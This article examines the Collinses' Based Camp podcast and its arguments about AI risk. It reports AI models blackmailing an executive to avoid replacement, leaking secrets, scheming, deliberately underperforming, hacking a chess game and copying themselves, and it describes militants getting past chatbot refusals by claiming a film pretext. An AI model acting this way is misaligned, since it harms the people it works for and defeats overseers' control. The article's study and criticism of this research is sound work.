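# Based Camp, Malcolm and Simone Collins's podcast, and its treatment of AI risk

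## The show, its hosts and its audience

*Based Camp* is a talk show on culture, politics and the future of humanity that Malcolm and Simone Collins, a married American couple, publish on YouTube, Substack and podcast apps. Newspapers mostly write about them as campaigners for pronatalism, the view that falling birth rates are a grave problem and that people should have more children. They have also regularly discussed artificial intelligence, as a secondary subject, since the show's first month. They reject the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and they debated it with him in 2023. They oppose slowing AI development and propose an alliance between humans and AIs, though they expect AI to cause a different kind of disaster from the one Yudkowsky predicts.

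### The hosts

The Collinses came to podcasting from business. Malcolm was a venture capitalist at TheVentures in South Korea, and Simone was managing director of Dialog, an invitation-only club that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. Together they run a wholesale travel agency, Travelmax. They also founded Pronatalist.org, a nonprofit that promotes higher birth rates, and wrote the five books of the *Pragmatist's Guide* series. *The Pragmatist's Guide to Governance* made the Wall Street Journal's bestseller list in March 2023, weeks before the show's first known episodes. In 2024 Simone ran as a Republican for the 150th district of the Pennsylvania House of Representatives and lost by 17.5 points.

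The description of *Based Camp* on its Apple page presents Malcolm as a neuroscientist and Simone as a marketer who both went on to start companies and write books. It also mentions their graduate degrees, from Stanford and Cambridge. Malcolm's Stanford degree is from the business school. As far as the public record shows, neither has worked in AI research. Their lack of professional authority in the field doesn't count against their arguments about AI, but it does mean those arguments have to be judged on their merits alone.

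### What they publish

"Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who disapproves. A blurb on Play Podcasts's page for *Based Camp* explains the name by promising talk that "does not fall into simple left right pandering" and is therefore both based and camp. The four earliest episodes in an archive of Collins and Collins's *Based Camp* feed (2023) are dated 8 May 2023. One of them, on communism, already includes a discussion of whether AI could make communism work. Thirty episodes appeared in under eight weeks, most around half an hour long.

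In a June 2026 conversation with Kirsche, a guest on *Based Camp*, Malcolm recalled that he and Simone had no interest in talking about politics at the start and held fairly progressive views. This doesn't fit the show's early episodes well. "Our Political Philosophy" and "Growing Up in the Progressive Cult" both came out within nine days of the communism episode. He may have meant the years before the show.

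The pace later settled at one episode every weekday. The *Based Camp* feed for autumn 2025 has thirty episodes for the thirty weekdays from 17 October to 27 November, Thanksgiving included, and they run from 36 minutes to an hour and a half. Outside directories agree on the rate:

- Podstatus's listing of *Based Camp* (2025) had 586 episodes on 13 August 2025.
- Fountain's listing of *Based Camp* had 710 around early February 2026.
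- Rephonic's page on *Based Camp* had 771 around the start of May 2026.
- Play Podcasts had 778 in mid-May 2026, or roughly 640 hours of audio with a median length of 47 minutes. Ninety-four of those episodes came out between 1 January and 13 May, a period with 95 weekdays.

If the couple have kept that up, the total passed 900 before December 2026, though that is an extrapolation and not a count.

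Most episodes are conversations between the two hosts. One brings notes, usually statistics or someone else's essay, and the other reacts, interrupts and digresses. Guests appear occasionally. The evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman appeared as early as June 2023, and Rephonic lists Geoffrey Miller, another evolutionary psychologist, the economist Catherine Pakaluk and the writer known as Raw Egg Nationalist among later guests. Another guest, Kirsche, is a conservative streamer who appears on screen as an animated character. A few episodes are closer to sermons, in which Malcolm reads a "tract" of Techno-Puritanism, the religion the couple created.

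Nearly everything is free. The exceptions are bonus episodes for paying Substack subscribers, such as *Will AI Podcasts Render Based Camp Obsolete?*, from around May or June 2026. (Reletter's entry for *Based Camp*, in a directory of newsletters, describes the Substack as entirely free, which that episode contradicts.)

The Substack posts often include software-generated transcripts, which anyone quoting the show relies on. Their quality varies. The hosts labelled one from May 2023 "very bad", and in one from 2026, RFAB.ai, the couple's AI chatbot service, appears as "our fab ai". The wording of any quotation from the show is therefore approximate, and the speaker is sometimes uncertain.

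### How many people watch

The best audience figure comes from Malcolm, who said in an early 2026 episode, *How Influencers Became Strictly Better Than Journalists*, that the channel gets 120,000 to 130,000 hours of watch time a month, with peaks near 200,000. No outside source confirms this, but YouTube shows channel owners their watch time, and Malcolm described the channel in the same episode as not particularly large.

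The comparisons made with the number are less reliable. Malcolm equates each host's influence with that of 44 New York Times journalists. The calculation starts with 385.7 million clicks a month at a minute and a half each, or about 9.6 million hours. Divided among 1,700 journalists, that is about 5,700 hours each. A show with 125,000 hours is therefore equivalent to 22 journalists, a figure Malcolm also gives, and each of its two hosts to 11. The 44 seems to come from doubling 22 instead of halving it.

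Malcolm also claims that an average Times story gets about as much engagement as an average *Based Camp* video, and estimates that such a story gets 2,500 to 8,700 complete readings. The estimate starts from 1.6 billion monthly page views and 7,000 articles, which would give about 229,000 views per article. Collins and Collins then exclude viral pieces to reach 10,000 to 25,000 views for a typical story, but they don't show the calculation.

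Watch time gives a rough estimate of the show's audience. At 22 episodes a month, 125,000 hours of monthly watch time comes to about 5,700 hours per episode, equivalent to some 7,000 people watching a median-length episode to the end. The number of views per episode could be lower, because older episodes account for some of those hours, or higher, because many viewers leave early. Audio listeners may add to the total. The estimate suggests that a typical episode has an audience in the thousands, perhaps the low tens of thousands.

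There are few independent measures of the show's audience. Apple's US page for *Based Camp* showed 127 ratings averaging 4.5 out of 5 around September 2025, and 155 averaging 4.4 by early June 2026. That is 28 new ratings in roughly nine months of daily episodes, although people who watch on YouTube have little reason to rate a show on Apple. Rephonic listed 392 ratings averaging 4.1 around May 2026. Its reviewers range from devoted to hostile, and a recurring complaint is that Malcolm talks over Simone.

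The directories don't list the YouTube subscribers, typical views per video, Substack subscribers or chart positions that would establish the size of the show's audience. Rephonic shows its audience numbers only to paying customers, and Reletter leaves the subscriber count blank.

### Press attention

Journalists began covering the Collinses before the podcast existed. Business Insider featured them in a piece on wealthy pronatalists in November 2022, The Telegraph profiled them in April 2023, and The Guardian did so in 2024. By February 2025 the couple had appeared in so many features that Yahoo News ran an article headlined "For the Love of God, Stop Profiling This Couple!" The New York Times included them in a piece on pronatalist women in April 2025. Much of the coverage is critical. Several writers accuse the couple of promoting eugenics, mainly because they favour genetically screening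 embryos. The Collinses have scoffed at the charge and disavow racism.

The most recent profile is Baxter's *Pronatalism is Desperate to Recruit Women Into Its Bizarre, Dark Reality* (2026), published in September by the newsletter The Persistent. Baxter places the couple on the "tech-savvy" new right and writes that pronatalists, for all the attention they receive, "remain a small constituency rather than a mass movement", a point that also applies to the podcast. Baxter attributes their influence to their political allies. The profile mentions AI, but as the future of homeschooling.

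The couple get far more press coverage than the size of their audience alone would explain. Most of it is about having children, and the profiles contain little about the hosts' views on AI risk.

The hosts act as if they don't care. In the episode on influencers, Malcolm mentions that the Times named them the week before, in an article about JD Vance expecting another child, and that none of their friends noticed. He thinks that *Based Camp* viewers also watch a cluster of like-minded channels, and that the cluster rivals a newspaper. He may well be right, but that comparison is for the whole cluster, not for *Based Camp* alone. The notes to a May 2026 episode, *Ben Shapiro's Crumbling Empire*, go further and count *Based Camp* among the "newer, more vital, fun, and adaptive voices" that are replacing older conservative media.

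### AI among the show's subjects

AI is a minority interest on *Based Camp*. It appears in three of the thirty titles from May and June 2023, one of the thirty from autumn 2025 and one of the twenty that ended on 13 May 2026. Sex, politics, fertility and the culture war take up most of the rest. But the subject never goes away, and titles undercount it, since AI often turns up inside episodes about something else. These are some of the episodes that give it a large place:

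- 19 May 2023: "What Religion Would AI Create?"
- 21 May 2023: "What AI Means for the Future of Our Species"
- 30 May 2023: "How AI Will Alter Class Conflict"
- 25 November 2025: "The X Location Dox Is Hiding A Much Bigger Story", on AI-generated posts and comments on social media
- About 20 February 2026: "Is Religion the Answer to AI Alignment?"
- 21 April 2026: "Reese Witherspoon Said Women Need to Learn to Use AI"
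- Mid-2026: "We Made AI Too Based: This Shouldn't Be Possible"
- Mid-2026: "Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?", on the movement against AI

The hosts also use AI heavily. In 2023 they had it write many of the episode descriptions, some of which open with a warning that "an evil AI" wrote them for search engines. In an episode from around September 2025, Malcolm describes pasting transcripts of the show into a chatbot for feedback on the arguments. The most frequent criticism is apparently of "us versus them" thinking.

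### The ideas behind the argument

"Alignment" in the February 2026 title means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. This is hard because nobody programs a modern AI's goals line by line.

The systems in question are mostly large language models (LLMs), which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. A further round rewards answers that people, or other programs, rate highly. The result is a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. If the developer lets the model run code and use the internet, it becomes an agent that can carry out long tasks by itself. No one can directly see what the model is aiming at during any of this. A model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to please its raters could give the same answers in every test and differ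 only later, in a situation that no test covered.

Whether that is a nuisance or a catastrophe depends on how capable the system is. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The second half of the definition matters for any proposal to share the world with AIs because, by this definition, people who lived comfortably under machines they could never overrule would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

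Much of the worry about AI risk comes from two overlapping groups, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. Its members set out to reason more carefully in general, and many of them concluded that AI was the most dangerous thing anyone was building. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to do the most good. It began largely with questions about charity, such as which charities save the most lives per dollar, and became a large funder of AI safety work. Many people belong to both groups, and many in each disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely disaster is.

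Accelerationism is the view that developers should build AI faster. Its supporters usually point to the diseases AI might cure, the wealth it might create, or the danger that a rival country develops it first. A person can hold this view and still take existential risk seriously, for instance if they think delay makes a bad outcome more likely.

AI weakens one argument for pronatalism. Baxter says pronatalists want more babies mainly because they fear economic collapse, but an economy in which machines do most of the work needs fewer workers. The Collinses also fear that whole cultures will die out for lack of children, which automation would not prevent.

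## Why the hosts think AI will behave like people

The Collinses disagree with Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly about what goals a superintelligent AI would have. Yudkowsky uses "superintelligent" to mean better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. He expects such a system to pursue goals that people would find pointless or strange. The hosts expect its goals to be much like ours, because today's AIs learned to think from human writing.

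### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

Yudkowsky wrote the fullest popular version of his argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A month after it came out, Soares discussed the subject with Spencer Greenberg, a podcaster who had been a guest on *Based Camp* in 2023. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025) introduces two of the main ideas: that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, and that training leaves AIs with "alien drives".

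Developers don't write a model's goals, so the model ends up with whatever goals happened to score well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show how far such goals can drift from what the training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who like sugar and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception as soon as they could, rather than people who want descendants above all else. Falling birth rates, the Collinses' main concern, are an example of the same drift. The gap between what people wanted and what natural selection rewarded stayed small until people had technology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap in an AI likewise to stay hidden until the AI is powerful enough to have options it never had in training.

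Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue that a mismatch would be fatal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, raw material and computers, and harder to reach for an AI that has been switched off. Agents with different goals therefore tend to want the same means, which AI safety writers call instrumental convergence. Humans use up resources, can switch an AI off and might build a rival one, so a superintelligence would have reason to get rid of us even if it didn't hate us. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would do so. Someone playing chess against a far stronger engine can't predict its moves either, but can predict who will win.

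The argument depends heavily on how wide the gap between rewards and goals is, and evolution is only one example of such a gap. Developers can also inspect and retrain their systems, and evolution had no equivalent process. The hosts reply to this part of the argument.

### The hosts' answer

The hosts start from much the same facts as Soares, but he infers that AI will be alien, while Malcolm Collins infers that it will be human. In an undated episode on AI models that lie, Malcolm credits Simone with the observation that humanity discovered AI rather than coding it, since engineers fed human text into fairly simple algorithms and intelligence emerged.

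Malcolm, who has an undergraduate degree in neuroscience from St Andrews, argues that the human brain may be a token predictor, the label critics use to dismiss LLMs (a token is a word or piece of a word). If both are predictors, and LLMs learned from what human brains produced, he thinks the two will probably organise themselves in similar ways, as aircraft wings came to resemble those of birds. He concludes that an AI will reason and react as a person does, and says it "broadly wants to be good, but it's sometimes vindictive".

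A September 2023 episode makes a bolder claim about intelligence in general, that advanced AI converges on a universal utility function, meaning a single ranking of which outcomes are better than others, and so will probably share human values. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about human text. If AIs resemble us because they learned from us, different training data should produce different minds, whereas the data shouldn't matter much in the end if every advanced mind comes to want the same things. In the episode on lying, Malcolm says that intelligence doesn't have to be pro-social, that the training data "really, really matters", and that a model trained only on posts from 4chan, an unruly message board, would behave like a troll. But elsewhere he guesses that all intelligences converge.

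Malcolm draws some of his evidence from his hobby of playing out fictional scenarios with chatbots. He finds it hard to keep them in a villain's part because they break character or steer the story somewhere nicer. But companies work hard to train commercial chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so one would expect them to be reluctant villains whatever they had picked up from human text. A better test would use a model that had not yet had that training.

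He also points out that a model trained to write bad code starts to behave immorally in other ways, and takes this as good news because it suggests that different kinds of good conduct are linked. The finding does suggest that, but it also suggests that a narrow change in training can broadly worsen a model's conduct, which is hard to reconcile with a firm tendency towards goodness.

The vindictive half of the prediction deserves more attention. Malcolm says he is very serious that people who have tried to delay or shut down AI projects will probably face consequences. He imagines an AI justifying this to itself by counting the children who die for every day that somebody holds it back. People do reason that way, sometimes with terrible results. A well-meaning superintelligence that held a grudge and that no one could overrule would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, even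 if it thought exactly as we do.

### What the brain studies show

Malcolm's claim about the brain draws on predictive coding, a prominent theory in neuroscience that the brain constantly guesses its next input and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. The studies he cites don't establish the stronger claim that prediction is *all* the brain does.

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients who were listening to a podcast. They found signs that the brain was predicting each word hundreds of milliseconds before the patient heard it. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening to sentences. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the "explainable variance", which is the part of the recorded response that isn't noise. To make such predictions, researchers find the weighted mix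 of a model's internal values that best tracks each recording. A good fit means that the model contains the information needed to predict the response, but the brain could be arriving at that response in a different way.

The third study, from 2023, found that different brain regions predict over different timescales, with areas towards the front predicting furthest ahead. Malcolm lists this among the similarities, but it could equally be listed among the differences, because LLMs are normally trained to predict only the next token.

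All three studies are about understanding language, and none measured what anybody wanted. A soldier and a pacifist listening to the same speech would probably show much the same activity in the language areas of the brain, since both have to follow the words, but they could respond to it very differently. So the studies give some support to the idea that LLMs and people process sentences in related ways, but almost none to the idea that they will share goals.

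### The dispute over orthogonality

In the same episode, Malcolm says events have disproved the orthogonality thesis, which he describes as Yudkowsky's idea that AIs will think so differently from humans that we won't be able to model them or predict what they do. He says a predictor trained on human data is the opposite of that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term differently, to claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes meet at right angles and a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other. The thesis is about which goals an AI could have, not how it would think or which goals are likely. Bostrom warned readers not to take it to mean that AIs would be unpredictable.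 One of his examples was a digital mind made from a human template, which might inherit that person's motives.

Human-like chatbots therefore can't refute the thesis, since they don't show that other kinds of AI are impossible. A reason why certain goals can't coexist with high intelligence could refute it. The universal utility function would be such a reason if anyone could show that it exists.

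The behaviour of LLMs does bear on the separate question of what goals training will produce. The hosts have a point here, because LLMs picked up a detailed understanding of human morality early, from text, and people can often follow their reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that AI would be a mind we couldn't understand at all. But a model can understand a value without holding it. To predict human writing well, it has to be able to continue both a saint's letters and a swindler's, and that ability doesn't determine which of them it will act like when given a task.

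Malcolm comes close to conceding Bostrom's point, which is roughly that people can give a capable system good goals or bad ones. He thinks that training a model on diversity policies, which he regards as racist, can give it goals he calls evil. He goes further in an undated episode on blackmail by AIs, where he says that AI lacks our biological drives and is moved by its learned patterns and "by the goals it is given".

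### Blackmail as self-defence

The blackmail episode is about *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic uses the term for a model choosing, unprompted, to harm the organisation it works for in order to protect itself or its goal. Malcolm reads long stretches of the study aloud, and the figures below are as he gives them.

Anthropic gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company and the goal of serving American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was going to shut the model down at five that afternoon and replace it with a system with a more global focus, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair. The models worked as agents, which means that a program carried out whatever action the model chose, added the result to the record and ran the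 model again.

The researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goal. Simone compares this to drowning a cat and being surprised when it resists. Her complaint has some merit, since the percentages don't measure how often AI agents blackmail people in ordinary use.

Anthropic then tested the two pressures separately. One version kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. Another kept the conflict, but the company in the scenario guaranteed that it would neither shut down nor restrict the model. This version tested whether the model would leak confidential blueprints to a rival firm.

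| Model family | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement alone | Leak: goal conflict, no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT | 80% | not given | 99% |
| Grok | 80% | 51% | 37% |

The hosts see all this as self-defence. Malcolm says AIs try to kill people when they think people are trying to kill them, and he calls that an incredibly human thing to do. Simone says most people would take drastic action in the same position.

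The middle column gives the hosts some support. In that version, the company said the replacement had the same goal and was better at the job. A model that cared only about its mission should have accepted the replacement, but most runs ended in blackmail. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had been good for it, or doubted that the new system shared their goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives and couldn't say how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive.

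Self-defence can't explain the results in the last column, though. Every model still leaked documents at least some of the time, even with no threat to its existence or freedom and no influence to gain. Leaking a file and blackmailing a person are different acts, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but Gemini and DeepSeek did harm more often here than when they faced replacement alone, while Claude and Grok did it less often. Anthropic concluded that either pressure could be enough by itself, but the hosts explain only one of them.

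Malcolm argues that the leaks are good behaviour, because we should want an AI that betrays its company when the company turns evil. But this company had only changed its strategy, and the models had no specific evidence that the email from the supposed rival was genuine. We can trust an AI this loyal to a line in its instructions only as much as we trust whoever wrote that line.

Claude's written reasoning, which Malcolm reads out, also fits his account less well than he thinks. Claude listed five options, and by Malcolm's own reading two of them avoided blackmail, although he says only one did. Claude could accept the shutdown or ask the executive to talk it over professionally. It rejected the first because it would fail its "core mission" and harm American interests, and the second because there was no time. Even in the case that looks most like self-defence, its written objection to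 being shut off was about the mission.

It is uncertain how well this evidence supports the hosts' view, partly because of their own account of decision-making. They argue that people don't know how they make decisions, and that the conscious mind takes credit for choices already made. They think the same is true of AIs. If so, what a model writes about its motives is weak evidence for any theory of those motives, including the hosts'.

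Another of Malcolm's claims probably rests on a misread chart. He says many models treat a cut in their autonomy as equivalent to murder, and cites blackmail rates of 96% for Claude, 79% for DeepSeek and 80% for Grok. He gives the same figures for the version with both pressures, and two different experiments are unlikely to have produced identical rates.

He also sees a trend, since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, almost never resorted to blackmail over replacement alone, while the newer Claude Opus 4 did so in 86% of runs. He calls this "utility convergence" and insists that it isn't instrumental convergence. Yet Claude Sonnet 3.6, which is older still, leaked the documents every time. And if more capable models do try harder to survive, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that too, arguing that survival is useful for nearly any goal, so the finding wouldn't favor the hosts' view over theirs.

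The hosts reasonably ask whether a human would do the same, but they never answer with evidence. Nobody ran the test on people, and it is hard to believe that four in five employees would blackmail a manager who was about to fire them. The hosts would say that the right comparison is with death, not dismissal. That depends on what an AI counts as itself. Malcolm notes that he can switch from Claude to Gemini in the middle of a task without the new model detecting the change, because each model receives the whole record so far. He concludes that an AI's identity lies in its memories, not in the underlying model. If he is right, a company that swapped the model but kept the memories should meet less resistance from the AI. He wishes Anthropic had tested this.

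Other tests raise doubts about self-defence as a general explanation. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had earlier found that several leading models would scheme against the people running them in pursuit of a goal. Malcolm Collins describes a clearer case in the episode on lying. Researchers told a ChatGPT model to win at chess against an opponent they described as very advanced. In his account, nobody threatened to shut the model down, but about nine times out of 10 it hacked the game to put itself in a winning position instead of playing.

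He defends the model by saying its instructions "kind of implied" that it was supposed to cheat. If so, the model was pursuing the goal it had been given and had nothing to defend itself against. The hosts could correctly reply that people also cheat when they are asked only to win. But then "it acts like a person" covers both cheating at a game and fighting back, and people can no longer use it to work out how to stay safe by treating AIs well.

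### The argument from the silent sky

Two older episodes are about whether AI will kill us. *Malcolm Got in a Heated Argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky at a Party*, from around October 2023, recounts the debate between the two men. The other is *Hard Mathematical Proof AI Won't Kill Us (The "Inverse Grabby Alien Hypothesis")*, whose argument Malcolm summarised in a December 2025 episode about cosmology.

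The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "grabby aliens" for civilisations that spread through space and take over what they reach. In *Robin Hanson*, Fridman reads out the starting assumption of Hanson's model, which is that if life must pass *n* hard steps to reach humanity's level, its chance of getting there rises as time to the power *n*. With six hard steps, doubling the time a planet has multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilisations should therefore arise late in the universe's history, which makes our early arrival a puzzle. Hanson's solution is that grabby civilisations will fill the universe and prevent later ones from appearing.

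In *Our Understanding of The Universe Has Been Turned On Its Head* (Collins and Collins, 2025), Malcolm says that life, complex organisms and intelligence were all close to inevitable on Earth, and that by inventing AI humanity has all but become a grabby species already. If AI is that easy to reach, many other species must have built it. He treats the chance of life as known and solves for the chance that an AI turns grabby, meaning that it constantly wants to expand and kill everything. He concludes that this basically never happens, since otherwise we would have seen it.

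We don't know how common civilisations are. We have only one planet to go on, and anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where every step towards intelligent life succeeded, however unlikely the steps were. Hanson's model assumes that some of them were very hard. It could also explain why we see no other civilisations, because grabby civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the light that would reveal them arrives only shortly before they do. Most observers who see an empty sky would see it whether or not such civilisations were common.

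The conclusion also doesn't follow from the silence, which is at most evidence that AIs rarely spread across galaxies. An AI could kill the species that built it and then stay at home, and the sky would look just as it does now.

The episode in which Malcolm repeats the argument also includes a rival explanation for the silence. Some astronomers think that the Milky Way sits inside a region about two billion light years across that contains unusually few galaxies. If so, he says, other civilisations may not have found the trip worthwhile, and he compares our galaxy to Hawaii. He allows that this might explain the silence instead, in which case the silence would not be evidence about AI.

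## Why they oppose slowing AI, and their quarrel with rationalists and effective altruists

Malcolm Collins does expect an AI disaster, but one caused by a rather stupid system. In the episode on AI models that lie, he imagines a weak language model that gets loose and keeps copying itself onto every machine it can reach until people can no longer use the internet, the power stations or much else. He calls this the "clogged artery apocalypse". He even sees an advantage in it, because a civilisation without a working internet could not build the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears.

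Malcolm also worries that an antinatalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into the world, might persuade a weak model to try to kill everyone. He thinks a stronger model would see through the argument. Most of his case against slowing AI depends on this difference between weak and strong models.

### Models that copy themselves

Malcolm's evidence for the copying is a December 2024 study by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. They took two open models, which anyone can download, and connected each to a program that let it run commands on a computer. Then they told each model to make a separate, working copy of itself. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) succeeded in 50% of trials, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of about the same size succeeded in 90%. The models could also copy themselves to escape a shutdown,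 and make copies that made more copies. Malcolm remarks that in nature we would call something that does this alive, or at least as alive as a virus.

But copying files that are already within reach is the easy part. To escape, a model would also have to get its files past its owner's security, rent or break into a computer to run on, and stay there unnoticed. In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested individual steps of this process with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The five leading models it tried could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Later that year, it reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%, so Malcolm's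 claim was premature rather than wrong, at least about the ability.

Self-copying software has nearly overwhelmed the internet once. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's program, spread to thousands of machines, by a common estimate a tenth of the internet at the time, and overloaded them by running too many copies of itself. The worm had no intelligence, so the scenario doesn't require much. But the worm was also tiny, whereas a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more memory than most home computers have. Running it takes expensive chips, and whoever pays for them will look into any use they can't explain.

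That protection is weakening as developers make smaller models more capable. This complicates the case for faster development, because the same progress that produces big, sensible models also produces small ones that could spread easily.

### Models that people talk into harm

In *How AI Revolutionized Terrorism*, a mid-2026 episode, Malcolm and Simone Collins discuss research by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, repair weapons and vehicles, and build explosives. Trained specialists in the camps ran several paid accounts at once and passed the answers to commanders in the field. If one model refused, they could try another, or claim the instructions were for a film. A former commander recalled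 how fighters had used AI to work out how to jump motorcycles over a trench that had stopped an earlier attack, and some of them died practising the jump.

Malcolm makes the good point that AI helps people most where they know least, so a badly trained group gains more than a professional army. But the interviews fit badly with his division between weak and strong models. Boko Haram was using leading commercial products, and the fighters said a story about a film could be enough to get around the safeguards. The interviews also fit badly with his belief that models trained on human writing won't do harm for long.

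The companies dispute some of this. Google said its experts had found the answers too vague to enable misuse, and Meta said Juelich's research relied on older models. Interviews show what fighters remember asking for, but they are weaker evidence of how much the answers helped.

The hosts' notes conclude that "there's no way to make AI safe" because any tool can be a weapon, and Simone gives the example of a hammer. But figures in the same notes suggest that safeguards, though they work poorly, do make AI models refuse some dangerous requests, which a hammer can't do. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit, gave more than two dozen leading models thousands of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, and the models refused outright 57% of the time. They turned down about 80% of the prompts on explosives, but only about a third of those on improvised chemical weapons.

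Malcolm's own remedy is to use AI to surveil everything outside the home and to eradicate terrorist groups and the communities around them, which amounts to arguing for attacks on civilians. Simone doubts that anyone will carry it out. She wants ordinary users to keep access to models with fewer restrictions.

### Would slowing down prolong the danger?

Malcolm Collins thinks the most advanced models would have the common sense not to break the internet by copying themselves, since that would defeat their own goals. Humanity is now in what he calls a "Twilight state", in which models can replicate but are sometimes stupid enough to fall for bad arguments. He says he is "absolutely petrified" of people who slow AI development, because they make that stage last longer. In the meantime, he would like well-trained models to spread first and use up the spare computing power, as healthy bacteria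 leave no room for harmful ones. These models would need something like an immune system to recognise a malicious copy.

Even if strong models are sensible, the argument has a gap, because new models don't remove old ones. Anyone who downloaded Llama or Qwen in 2024 can still run it. In a few years, this year's best open model will be considered weak, but it will be far more capable than today's weak models. So faster progress doesn't end the twilight by itself, and the argument depends entirely on the defenders.

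The evidence in Malcolm's own episode also doesn't show that models become more sensible as they become more capable. In the Apollo Research tests he reads out, the older GPT-4 did none of the scheming the researchers were looking for, while the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic did nearly all of it. When the researchers confronted the models, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus confessed about 80% of the time, but OpenAI's newer o1 did so less than 20% of the time. Some models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead the developers to train the skill out of them. Malcolm also assures listeners that bad arguments won't work on strong models, but a few minutes later he says that weaker models have already converted stronger ones to their ideology. If so, a large number of foolish models could corrupt the strong ones he is counting on as defenders.

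Newer figures support his view better. Gray Swan, a security start-up, ran AI agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) and counted how often they cheated on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The strongest models cheated least, and Google's newer model cheated far less than its older one.

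The best case for slowing down starts from the hosts' idea of a twilight and draws the opposite lesson. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argues that humanity gets no second try with a superintelligence. People made aircraft safe by studying crashes. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence would also be the last, people have to learn beforehand, from systems that are capable enough to fail in instructive ways but too weak to kill everyone. Today's systems fit that description, so on this view, hurrying through the present stage gives up the only chance to practice.

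More time also lets engineers fix the software holes that a runaway model would use, companies make their models harder to steal, and researchers find out whether a method that stops models from cheating in one test works anywhere else. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). This is close to the immune system that Malcolm wants, and the defenders got a head start because Anthropic delayed the release.

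Malcolm's argument is much better against a partial slowdown. If only the careful companies stop, the careless ones catch up, and the best defensive models stop improving while everyone else's get better. This is roughly what worries him about China. In an August 2026 episode, Collins and Collins admit that Chinese models, which Malcolm used to laugh at, have become very good, and that they use nothing else to generate video. Malcolm regards America as the only hope for Western civilisation and says that no other issue is as critical to him as bills restricting AI. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses one answer, which is for the United States, China and other countries to stop together. That may not be politically achievable, but the danger of falling behind China is an objection to America stopping alone, not to an agreement that both countries keep.

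The hosts more or less call themselves accelerationists. In the August episode, Malcolm says that "us" would once have been the effective accelerationist faction, which he thinks has since merged with the online right. His argument about the twilight is about safety, though, not wealth or cures.

Malcolm warns that AIs may punish their opponents, and jokes as he does so about people falling out of windows and a newsreader welcoming the new overlords. If he is right, that is a reason to be more careful about building such AIs.

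### The quarrel with rationalists and effective altruists

The Collinses know the people they are arguing with. Both spoke at Manifest 2024, a festival in Berkeley about prediction markets (where people bet on future events), as did Yudkowsky, Soares and Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. The organiser who invited most of the speakers said he had enjoyed the couple's books and supported pronatalism himself. Manifest's organisers came from the effective altruist community, though it wasn't an effective altruist event. The same organiser guessed that 15–25% of attendees were effective altruists.

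The hosts make their complaint most fully in *Understanding The Morality of the Elite Technocrat*, where they discuss Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. In 2015 Askell and MacAskill wrote an article arguing that the killing of Cecil, a famous lion in Zimbabwe, might have been good for animals, because lions kill so many of them. They considered the objection that the prey might live such miserable lives that an early death would be a mercy, and answered that we would then seem to have a reason to kill the prey as well.

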